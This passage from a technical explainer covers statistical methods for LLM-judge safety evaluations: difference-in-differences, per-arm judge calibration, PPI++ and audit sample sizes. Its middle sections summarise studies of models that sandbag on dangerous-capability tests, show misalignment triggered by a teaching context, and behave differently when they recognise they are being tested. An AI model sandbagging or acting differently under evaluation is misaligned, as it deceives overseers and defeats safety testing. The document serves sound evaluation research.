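The choice of scale can even reverse the sign. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, sent 199 harmful and 200 benign requests to four open models in English and five Indian languages. Each request followed either a plain opening line or the same line with a note that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation. On average, the note raised refusals of harmful requests by 13.8 points and of benign requests by 3.9. These are the results for one model, Gemma 3 27B, in Kannada:

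| | Plain line | With the note | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 93.0% | 98.0% | +5.0 | +1.305 |
| Benign requests refused | 14.5% | 25.5% | +11.0 | +0.702 |
| Double difference | | | −6.0 | +0.603 |

The note affected benign requests more in percentage points but harmful requests more in log-odds, multiplying the odds of refusal by 3.7 for harmful requests and by 2.0 for benign ones. Both calculations are correct, and a refusal rate that starts at 93% cannot rise by 11 points. With about 200 requests of each kind, the difference-in-differences of −6.0 points has a margin of error of about ±6.3 points, and the log-odds estimate is also compatible with zero. The table therefore shows how much the scale matters, but it doesn't establish which requests the note affected more.

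Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, showed that parallel trends hold on every scale essentially only if the population splits into two parts. One part is as good as randomly assigned to the two groups, and the other would have had the same distribution of outcomes in both periods without treatment. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) adds that most studies using the method are unlikely to meet these conditions.

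Roth and Sant'Anna show that recoding the two values of a yes-or-no outcome never breaks parallel trends. Their result doesn't cover log-odds, which transform the rate in each cell rather than the individual outcomes.

Roth and Sant'Anna also give a test that an evaluator could adapt to graded scores. If trends are parallel on every scale, adding the comparison group's change to the treated group's starting distribution must give a possible distribution. With American wages from 2007 to 2015, it gave a negative number of workers earning about $5 to $7 an hour. For graded scores, suppose 4% of the trained model's answers score 7 out of 7 without the trigger, and the trigger lowers that share by 6 points in the untrained model. The implied share is −2%, which is impossible, so trends are not parallel on every scale and the choice of scale matters.

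The choice of scale can't change the sign of the double difference in rates if both arms have the same rate in the first condition, or if the comparison arm's rate doesn't change. Otherwise, the evaluator should choose the scale before seeing the results and publish all four rates so that readers can try another. Percentage points suit a judge whose false alarms add to the rate, and they also measure the extra harmful answers directly. Log-odds suit side-by-side verdicts, where a constant position bias is additive on that scale.

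### A yes-or-no judge with different errors in each arm

A judge may have one sensitivity and specificity for the untrained model and another for the trained one, while the trigger makes no difference to either. Using the subscript 1 for the trained arm and 0 for the untrained arm, the observed rate in the trained arm is:

observed rate = (1 − Sp1) + J1 × true rate

The first term is the floor of false alarms that the judge raises even if no answer is harmful. It is the same with and without the trigger, so it drops out of the change within the arm. The same happens in the untrained arm, which leaves:

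observed double difference = J1 × (true change in trained arm) − J0 × (true change in untrained arm)

The floors cancel even though they differ between the arms, which wouldn't happen in a simple difference between models. But each arm's change is still multiplied by its own Youden's J. If both values of J are above zero, the difference-in-differences has the correct sign when the untrained arm doesn't react to the trigger, or when the two arms change in opposite directions.

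The sign can be wrong when both arms change in the same direction. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 on the untrained model, but 0.70 and 0.90 on the trained one:

| | Without trigger | With trigger | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, true | 10% | 25% | +15 |
| Trained, true | 10% | 30% | +20 |
| Untrained, observed (J = 0.85) | 13.5% | 26.25% | +12.75 |
| Trained, observed (J = 0.60) | 16% | 28% | +12 |

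The true double difference is +5 points, but the observed one is −0.75. The trained arm's true change is 1.33 times the untrained arm's, but the judge's J is 1.42 times as high on the untrained arm, which reverses the order of the observed changes. The simple difference between the models with the trigger present is +1.75 points, which has the right sign but is smaller than the true gap of 5. The trained arm's extra misses lower the observed gap by 6.5 points, and its extra false alarms raise it by 3.25.

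Dividing each arm's change by its own J would correct this, but dividing both by the same J wouldn't. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that sharing one calibration between models can make a comparison point in the wrong direction with high apparent confidence. Fiedler recommends checking both J and how much it differs between the models.

If the judge's errors differ by condition but not by arm, the gap between the models in each condition is multiplied by that condition's J. The difference-in-differences therefore keeps the correct sign if the models are equally harmful without the trigger.

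### Double differences on real language models

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) uses a difference-in-differences to measure how much better a language model predicts a text because it has trained on it. Comparing the model's predictions before and after training on the text would include the model's general improvement. Comparing the text with one the model never saw would include any difference in difficulty, for example if the developers had removed duplicates only from the training texts. Lesci and colleagues instead subtracted the improvement on unseen texts from the improvement on the training texts over the same period.

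They did this for Pythia, a family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using about 14,300 training texts, 2,000 unseen texts and 96 points during training. Larger models memorised more and for longer, and the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. Many texts left no detectable trace by the end of the first pass through the data, while those seen most recently left the strongest. The outcome was the log of the probability that the model gave each text, so no judge was involved. The estimates depend on parallel trends on that scale. They would be wrong if, without training on them, the training texts would have become easier to predict at a different rate from the unseen texts.

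*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tried to expose models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, with prompts meant to draw out their full ability. The gain from these prompts did not differ significantly between sandbagging and honest cases. When the researchers subtracted the gain that the same prompts gave to each model's original version, the sandbagging models generally improved more. An outside evaluator can't use this difference-in-differences without access to the original version. It is also less informative near a ceiling, as on tic-tac-toe, where the original was already almost perfect.

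Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested for triggers like the one in the developer's example. They trained GPT-4.1 on requests for insecure code that gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class, and trained control models on secure code. They then asked eight open questions, 100 times each, either plainly or inside a message about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes. Language-model judges marked answers as misaligned if, for example, they were sexist:

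| Training data | Plain questions | Questions in a teaching context |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |
| Secure code | near 0% | near 0% |

The double difference is about 7 points, though the paper doesn't calculate it. An evaluation with only the plain questions would have made the two models look equally safe. The near-zero rates for the control models suggest that the teaching context alone doesn't cause many false positives.

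An error limited to the fourth cell is harder to rule out. The researchers discarded answers that were incoherent or contained code, and the teaching context may have led the first model to write code more often than the control. Its 7.1% would then come from a more heavily filtered set of answers. The effect also depended on the model, since GPT-4o with the same training reached only 0.3% in the teaching context. A different experiment had a much larger effect. GPT-4.1 trained on a mix containing 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers 43.3% of the time when told to format its answers as code, and at most 2.1% of the time otherwise.

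### When a model recognises the test

Every correction so far assumes that the models behave in the test as they would in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make that assumption false. If one arm recognises the test more often in one condition, and behaves better when it does, the true rate in that cell changes, and even a perfect judge would measure the changed rate.

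Suppose the trained model recognises 40% of the triggered requests as part of a test and refuses them. The harmful share in that cell is 18%, compared with 30% in real use, and the double difference is 8 points instead of 20. If both models recognised and refused 40% of the requests in every cell, the rates would be 6%, 6%, 6% and 18%, and the double difference would be 12 points, which is too small but has the right sign.

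There is evidence that models differ in how often they recognize evaluations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute of two successive versions of Claude. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the older Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. An evaluator who counted only spontaneous mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

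How often a model recognises a test also depends on the kind of request. Donnelly and colleagues trained a Qwen model to add a symbol to its answer whenever it classified a request as a test. With a system prompt that mentioned this behaviour, the model added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers to MMLU exam questions, but to only 5.0% of its answers to harmful requests. The model was artificial and relied on obvious cues, so these rates may not apply to ordinary models. A double difference between exam questions and harmful requests could still compare a condition that the model recognises as a test with one that it doesn't.

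Whether recognition changes behaviour enough to matter is less settled. In the study by Garg and colleagues, the note about a safety evaluation changed the order of the models in English:

| Model | Harmful requests refused, plain line | Harmful requests refused, with the note |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M | 82.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.9% | 91.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 75.9% | 84.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9% | 87.9% |

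Gemma went from 4.0 points behind Qwen2.5 to 3.5 points ahead. The increase for Gemma alone has a 95% interval of about 11 to 21 points, so the exact order is uncertain. The note also said that unsafe responses would count as failures, so the models may have treated it as an instruction to refuse. A fairer comparison used two notes that both said responses were logged, in one case to improve the product and in the other for review by a safety team. Refusals were 4.6 points higher with the note about safety review, averaged over all models and languages.

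Other results point to smaller effects. Knecht and colleagues (2026), cited by Donnelly and colleagues, inserted or removed statements about being tested in the reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on the answers. But this experiment changed only the stated reasoning, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

An evaluator can't yet measure silent recognition reliably and subtract its effect. Donnelly and colleagues tried three families of methods, including ten simple classifiers, to predict their model's symbol from its internal activations, and none consistently beat chance. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses two cruder measures: how often a model mentions a test unprompted, and how well it can tell tests from real use when asked. Taking both measures in all four cells would at least reveal large differences in recognition. *Evaluation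 Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested too often.

Making the test look more like real use addresses the cause. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a detector classified at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for simulated deployments was much closer to the rate for real conversations.

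Sometimes the evaluator wants to measure the reaction to a test. *Propensities Please* (2026) used invented documents to teach the model Kimi K2.6 that high scores on dangerous-capability tests would lead to penalties. Before and after this training, the model answered ordinary questions with or without a note saying they were part of such a test. With the note, it sandbagged on 43% of questions before the training and 96% after. Without the note, it never sandbagged. The double difference of 53 points measures how much the training changed the model's behavior when it believed it was being tested, so removing that belief would remove the effect the evaluator wants to measure.

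### What the extra cells cost

A difference-in-differences needs four cells instead of two, and each adds noise. If the cells are independent and equally noisy, its variance is twice that of a simple difference with the same number of answers per cell. With the same total number of answers, the variance is four times as large, because each cell also has half as many answers.

Using the same prompts in all four cells reduces the noise but may not narrow this gap. If every pair of cells is equally correlated, pairing shrinks both variances by the same factor. Lesci and colleagues show that their double difference has a lower variance than a simple difference when each text's scores before and after training correlate above 0.5. This holds because their simple difference compares two different sets of texts, so it can't benefit from pairing.

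In the trigger example, suppose the developer collects 4,000 judged answers and treats them as independent. The simple comparison between models, with 2,000 answers per cell, has a standard error of 1.4 points, compared with 2.5 for the double difference. If the double difference is unbiased, it is more accurate on average whenever the simple comparison has a bias of more than about 2.1 points. The style error here is 6 points, so the double difference is much more accurate. With 400 answers in total, the threshold rises to about 6.5 points, and the simple comparison is slightly more accurate despite its 6-point bias.

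## How can an evaluator detect and repair a bias that did not cancel?

Even a difference-in-differences doesn't remove a judge error that affects only one cell. Tests for such errors range from a few dollars of judge calls to thousands of human labels. The cheap tests can show that a comparison is biased, but a comparison that passes them may still be biased.

### Arms that should tie

The cheapest test gives the judge the same answers twice, as if they came from two arms. The true difference is zero, so any difference beyond noise comes from the evaluation itself, for example from a file name that reveals the arm. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested three language-model judges on four texts that no language model had helped to write. Each judge rated each text 152 times under each of six file names, such as "Document" and "Document_from_Claude", on a scale from 0 to 10.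 The 10,944 ratings cost about $36.

Changing only the file name changed the ratings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated a text 0.28 points higher when the file name credited a rival model than when it credited nobody. Ratings averaged only 0.10 points lower when the name credited Claude than when it credited a rival, but the difference was +0.75 on one text and −0.56 and −0.49 on two others. An evaluation can therefore pass this test on average and still have large errors within a category of prompts.

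Evaluators also need to run the test in their own pipeline. In Popov's main experiment, where the text was part of the prompt, Claude's name raised Sonnet's rating of one text by 0.69 points. In a different setup, where the text was uploaded as a file, the same name lowered the rating by 0.28 points. Hiding the labels prevents these effects, which Chae and colleagues also found, so for a blinded evaluation the test mainly checks that the blinding worked. The test can't show how the judge reacts to differences in style, because both arms contain the same words.

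A placebo arm tests whether the judge reacts to style. The evaluator has one arm's answers rewritten in the other arm's style, with the same content, and the judge scores both versions. In the safety-training example, the judge flagged 305 of the earlier model's 1,000 answers. Suppose it flags 270 after a rewrite into the trained model's layout and tone, because 45 verdicts changed from harmful to harmless and 10 changed the other way. The content is the same, so the true difference is zero and style alone lowered the rate by 3.5 points, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 4.9. About 3.5 points of the observed 17-point drop could then come from style.

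*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that changes of tone alone flipped about 2% of two safety judges' correct verdicts, several times those judges' noise on identical input. The same changes flipped at most 0.6% of the other language-model judges' correct verdicts.

A placebo arm tests only the style changes that the rewriter makes. A rewriter can shorten an answer or add headings, but it can't turn harmful instructions into a refusal without removing the harm, so the test can't show how the judge treats refusals. The rewriter can also introduce its own bias. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) used the model Command R to write longer versions of answers, and warns that this may have affected the results for judges from the same model family. Evaluators should also check a sample of the rewrites for changes in content.

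### Answers of known quality

Evaluators can also test a judge on answers they have built to a known quality. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) assembled answers to factual questions from a stock of true and false statements, and padded about half of the answers with elaboration that added no content. Each set of 30 answers contained exactly five that were entirely true. The researchers had fifteen judges compare the answers in pairs, then ranked the answers by wins. Seven judges put the five true answers on top in every set, though none of them judged more than three sets. GPT-4o-mini's top fives contained only 56% of the true answers. In a separate test with pairs of equal content, GPT-4o-mini preferred the padded answer every time.

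A safety evaluator could test the judge on plain refusals, harmless answers to alarming questions, and old answers that experts agreed were harmful, with versions in each arm's style. A judge that fails is unreliable, but one that passes may still fail on real answers, because answers written for a test are usually clearer cases.

### What a second judge adds

Rescoring everything with a judge from an unrelated developer roughly doubles the cost of judging, and the result is easy to misread. Suppose both judges use the same definition of harm and each judge's error rates are the same in both arms. A judge with a J of 0.85 will then measure a true drop of 20 points as 17 points, and a judge with a J of 0.45 will measure it as 9, so a difference in size alone isn't evidence of arm-dependent bias. If the two judges find effects in opposite directions and noise can't explain the conflict, that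 is strong evidence that at least one has an arm-dependent bias, because equal error rates can't reverse a difference when J is above zero.

Agreement between the judges is much weaker evidence, because judges from different developers can share a bias. The study that swapped judges on Chatbot Arena showed this. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), for example, the judges' ratings of an answer's wordiness correlated at 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings.

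### What more verdicts can't settle

Without outside information, an evaluator can't separate quality from bias by collecting more verdicts. An arm's observed average is its true average, T1, plus the judge's average error, b1. Raising T1 by any amount and lowering b1 by the same amount leaves the observed average unchanged, so the scores fit both pairs of values equally well.

Xu and colleagues prove the equivalent result for side-by-side verdicts. Let q be an answer's quality, x a feature such as elaboration, c the judge's taste for that feature, and b the advantage of coming first. When A comes first:

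log-odds that A wins = (qA + c × xA) − (qB + c × xB) + b

Adding k times x to every answer's quality and subtracting k from the judge's bias, c, leaves every predicted verdict unchanged. Suppose an elaborated answer (x = 1) beats a plain one (x = 0) by 1.0 in log-odds once position bias has cancelled. The elaborated answer may be better by 1.0 with an unbiased judge, better by 0.2 with a bias of 0.8, or worse by 0.5 with a bias of 1.5. In 48 sets of real verdicts, every value of c that the researchers tried fitted equally well to four decimal places. This was true of the largest sets as well as the smallest, although the largest had 26 times as many comparisons.

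An evaluator can measure position bias by having the judge compare the same two answers in both orders. The position advantage, b, is half the difference between A's log-odds when it comes first and when it comes second. This works only if the advantage is the same for every answer. The evaluator can't measure length bias this way, because changing an answer's length changes the answer.

A length correction that uses only verdicts must therefore assume something about quality, usually that it is unrelated to length. That assumption fails for SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries in which people tended to rate longer summaries higher. With the length correction, the method found 43% of the best summaries, compared with 52% without it.

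Xu and colleagues describe two ways to supply the missing information. In one, an evaluator writes the same content in a plain and an elaborated version. Quality then cancels when the two versions are compared, leaving c and the position term. The versions must differ in nothing else, and the same condition applies to RATE's rewrites.

The other way is to collect some trusted labels and apply the correction only if the corrected scores agree with them at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With 10 or more labelled comparisons, this rule never applied the correction where length reflected real quality. However, it applied a useful correction only 34% of the time with 10 labels and 59% with 40.

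Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, limit the effect of bias without labels. They measure how far a judge's scores move when, for example, the formatting changes. They then shrink the scores and add random noise, so that a change of that size is unlikely to move the final scores by more than a chosen amount. The guarantee covers only biases no larger than the measured ones. It doesn't cover accuracy, because if a judge underrates one arm, adding noise that averages zero doesn't correct the error.

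### Correcting the scores with human labels

Human labels can expose an error in either arm. Schultzberg notes that labels from both arms are enough to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity in each arm. The labelled answers should be a random sample from each arm, including answers that the judge cleared, and the labellers shouldn't know which arm an answer came from.

The older way to use the labels, the Rogan-Gladen correction, comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening. Sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) determine how a true rate becomes an observed one, and the correction reverses the calculation:

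corrected rate = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The denominator is J. In the safety-training example, the trained model's 13.5% becomes (0.135 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85 = 10% and the earlier model's 30.5% becomes 30%, which are the true rates.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies this correction to language-model judges and adds an interval that allows for uncertainty in Se and Sp. Let o be the observed rate, p the corrected rate, n the number of judged answers, and m0 and m1 the numbers of labelled harmless and harmful answers in the calibration set. Then, apart from small-sample adjustments:

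variance = [o(1 − o)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m0 + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m1] / J²

Halving J quadruples the variance if everything else stays the same. When harm is rare, the m0 term matters most, so most of the labels should go to harmless answers. For the trained model, with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labels, splitting the labels equally between harmless and harmful answers gives a standard error of 2.7 points. The paper's rule assigns about 164 labels to harmless answers and 36 to harmful ones, which lowers the standard error to 2.3 points.

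Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make them more precise. Its refined version, PPI++, is:

corrected rate = harmful share of labelled answers + λ × (judge's rate on the other answers − judge's rate on the labelled answers)

Suppose people label 200 extra answers from the trained model and find 24 harmful, or 12%. The judge flags 15% of those 200 answers but 13.5% of the other 1,000, which suggests that the labelled sample happened to contain too many harmful answers. With λ = 0.55, the estimate is 12 + 0.55 × (13.5 − 15) = 11.2%, closer to the true rate of 10%.

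PPI++ sets λ to minimize the variance. If the judge is nearly useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the labels. Rogan-Gladen instead divides by J, which is then close to zero, so its estimate becomes very unstable. In this example, the standard error is 1.6 points with PPI++, 2.1 with the labels alone and 2.3 with Rogan-Gladen. It isn't unusual for Rogan-Gladen to do worse than the labels alone. On Chatbot Arena data, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* found that none of seven judges was accurate enough for the correction to beat the same number of human labels used alone, even with unlimited judge scores.

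An advantage of Rogan-Gladen is that the calibration set and the test set can contain different shares of harmful answers. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed this in a comparison with another method, which learns how trusted scores vary with the judge's scores. That method was less robust to a change in the share of positives, but it needed far fewer trusted labels, each of which cost about 16 times as much as a judge's score in that study.

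### One calibration set or one per arm?

A developer may want to reuse labels from the earlier model's answers to correct the judge's rate on the trained model. Rogan-Gladen can be used this way if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models, but PPI++ in its usual form can't. Suppose 30% of the earlier model's answers are harmful, and the judge flags 30.5% of them and 13.5% of the trained model's answers. With λ at 0.55, PPI++ would estimate the trained model's harmful share as 30 + 0.55 × (13.5 − 30.5) = 20.7%, twice the true rate.

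Only λ = 1/J, or 1.18, gives the correct 10%. Fiedler proves that PPI++ with this value is the same as Rogan-Gladen, so an evaluator who uses a shared calibration set loses the added precision of PPI++.

With shared calibration, the corrected difference is the observed difference divided by J. If the judge's errors differ between arms, then with enough data:

corrected difference = true difference + [(Se1 − Se0) × p1 − (Sp1 − Sp0) × (1 − p1)] / J0

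The term in square brackets is the arm-dependent bias in the raw difference. Dividing by J0 makes this bias larger. Because J0 is positive, the division doesn't change the sign of the difference, so shared calibration can't repair a reversed result. For the support agent, it would turn a false loss of 0.25 points into a false loss of 0.29.

Using a separate calibration set for each arm doubles the labelling but removes the assumption that the judge treats the arms alike. The labelled answers must still resemble the answers being tested. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which compares Rogan-Gladen with prediction-powered inference, leaves a shift in response style between calibration and test data as an open problem. Safety training can cause such a shift if the labelled answers come from the model before training.

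### A test of the corrections on real data

Fiedler tried these methods on answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro exam questions. The questions have an answer key, so the true difference between the models was known. A judge read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration. The shared correction used labels for Qwen's answers only, as if Qwen were the existing model and Gemma the new one.

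These are the results with Mistral Large as the judge. Differences are Gemma minus Qwen, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| J on Gemma's answers | 0.094 | 0.397 |
| J on Qwen's answers | 0.382 | 0.516 |
| Difference in J | −0.289 (−0.456 to −0.125) | −0.119 (−0.253 to +0.016) |
| True difference in accuracy | +0.048 | +0.003 |
| Raw judge scores | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.046 (−0.078 to −0.016) |
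| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) |
| Rogan-Gladen, one set per model | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) | −0.037 (−0.176 to +0.081) |
| PPI++, one set per model | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) | −0.009 (−0.084 to +0.059) |

In biology, Gemma was more accurate than Qwen, but its raw score was 12.7 points lower. The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers and only 74.6% of Gemma's. Shared calibration divided the raw difference by the judge's J for Qwen, 0.382, which widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points and left the true difference well outside the interval. Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections avoided that mistake but gave an interval too wide to be useful.

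PPI++ identified the right winner with the same number of labels as the shared correction, but its estimate was three times the true difference, and its interval excluded the true value. Doubling the labels gave an estimate of +0.142 and a narrower interval, which also excluded the true value. Chance may be part of the reason, because PPI++ depends mostly on the labelled questions when J is this low, and Gemma may have done unusually well on them. Both versions drew their labels from the same third of the questions, so labelling more of that third wouldn't have corrected the error if the third itself was unrepresentative.

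Fiedler recommends checking J and its difference between the models. In biology, both clearly indicated a problem, since J was close to zero for Gemma and the interval for the difference excluded zero. In mathematics, the same diagnostics looked fairly reassuring, since both values of J were moderate and the interval for their difference included zero. Yet the raw scores and the shared correction both put Qwen ahead, with intervals that excluded a tie, when the two models were practically tied.

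Checking sensitivity separately would have given a warning in mathematics. Mistral Large's sensitivity was 6.0 points lower for Gemma (interval 2.1 to 9.9 points), while the less certain estimate of specificity widened the interval for J. But this check can also fail. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, neither sensitivity nor specificity differed significantly between the models, yet the shared correction gave a false difference of −0.057 with an interval that excluded zero. A gap that isn't statistically significant can still matter when two models are nearly equal.

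A correct result can also be luck. On law questions, Mistral Large's raw scores gave a difference of +0.025, close to the true +0.026. Its J was only 0.14 for one model and 0.18 for the other, so a judge this weak with equal error rates for both models would have shown a difference of less than +0.005. Both models' scores were far too high by nearly the same amount, and the small difference left between them happened to match the true one.

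PPI++ with labels for each model was the most reliable method across the four subjects Fiedler tested. When the warning signs are bad, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim instead of choosing the method with the most favourable estimate.

### What an audit costs

Suppose the developer wants to know whether the judge's sensitivity fell from 0.90 on the earlier model to 0.87 on the trained one. For an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the 5% significance level, the developer needs this many labelled harmful answers in each arm:

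(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Only 10% of the trained model's answers are harmful, so people would have to label about 17,700 of its answers, chosen at random, and about 5,900 from the earlier model. Labelling mainly flagged answers would save less work than it seems to, because sensitivity depends on the harmful answers the judge misses, and only about one in 87 of the trained model's cleared answers is harmful. With 17,700 labels, the developer would know the trained model's harmful share to within half a percentage point and wouldn't need the judge.

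Checking the judge's average error in each arm takes fewer labels, and a gap between these averages distorts the measured difference between arms. In the safety-training example, the average error is 0.5 points before training and 3.5 after. Detecting this 3-point gap takes about 1,040 random labelled answers per arm, which is still more than the 1,000 answers per arm that the developer collected.

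However, an evaluator can correct for a bias without detecting it. With 200 labelled and 1,000 judged answers per arm, PPI++ estimates the drop with a standard error of about 2.6 points, assuming the arms are independent, compared with 3.9 for the labels alone. An estimated drop of 20 points would have a 95% interval from about 15 to 25, which is precise enough to confirm a large improvement but not to measure a small one.

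### How large an error would reverse the result?

An evaluator who can't label answers in both arms can calculate how much the judge's errors would have to differ between the arms to explain the whole result. For the observed drop from 30.5% to 13.5%, this calculation uses the judge's errors on the earlier model, perhaps known from an older audit. Correcting for those errors gives a real harmful share of 30%, which would be the same for the trained model if training had changed nothing. With specificity unchanged at 0.95, false alarms would account for 3.5 of the 13.5 points, leaving 10 points for harmful answers the judge caught. The judge's sensitivity on the trained model would then be 10/30, or 0.33. The real harmful share could have risen only if sensitivity was below that.

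Now suppose that the next version lowers the observed rate from 13.5% to 12.0%, in a test large enough for noise to be negligible. With equal errors, the true drop would be 1.8 points. Much smaller changes in the judge would explain this result:

| Observed drop | Sensitivity that would explain it | Specificity that would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| 30.5% to 13.5% | 0.33 instead of 0.90 | none |
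| 13.5% to 12.0% | 0.75 instead of 0.90 | 0.967 instead of 0.95 |

Each entry changes one error rate and keeps the other fixed. A change in specificity alone could not explain the first drop, because the judge would still flag 90% of the harmful answers, and those flagged answers make up 27% of all answers.

An evaluator can use past audits to help judge which of these changes are plausible. In Fiedler's study, the largest gaps between two models were 24 points in sensitivity and 16 in specificity. Judging error alone could explain the first drop only if sensitivity fell by 57 points, which is very unlikely given those gaps. The second drop could be explained by changes much smaller than the gaps Fiedler found. If an audit of the same judge on similar models provides confidence intervals for the gaps, Schultzberg suggests using the outer ends of those intervals as the maximum gaps, which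 gives a range of possible true differences.

A developer who reports the second drop should therefore add that a 1.7-point rise in the judge's specificity would be enough to explain it. Detecting a rise of that size, with the same 80% chance and 5% level, would take about 2,250 labelled harmless answers from each version.
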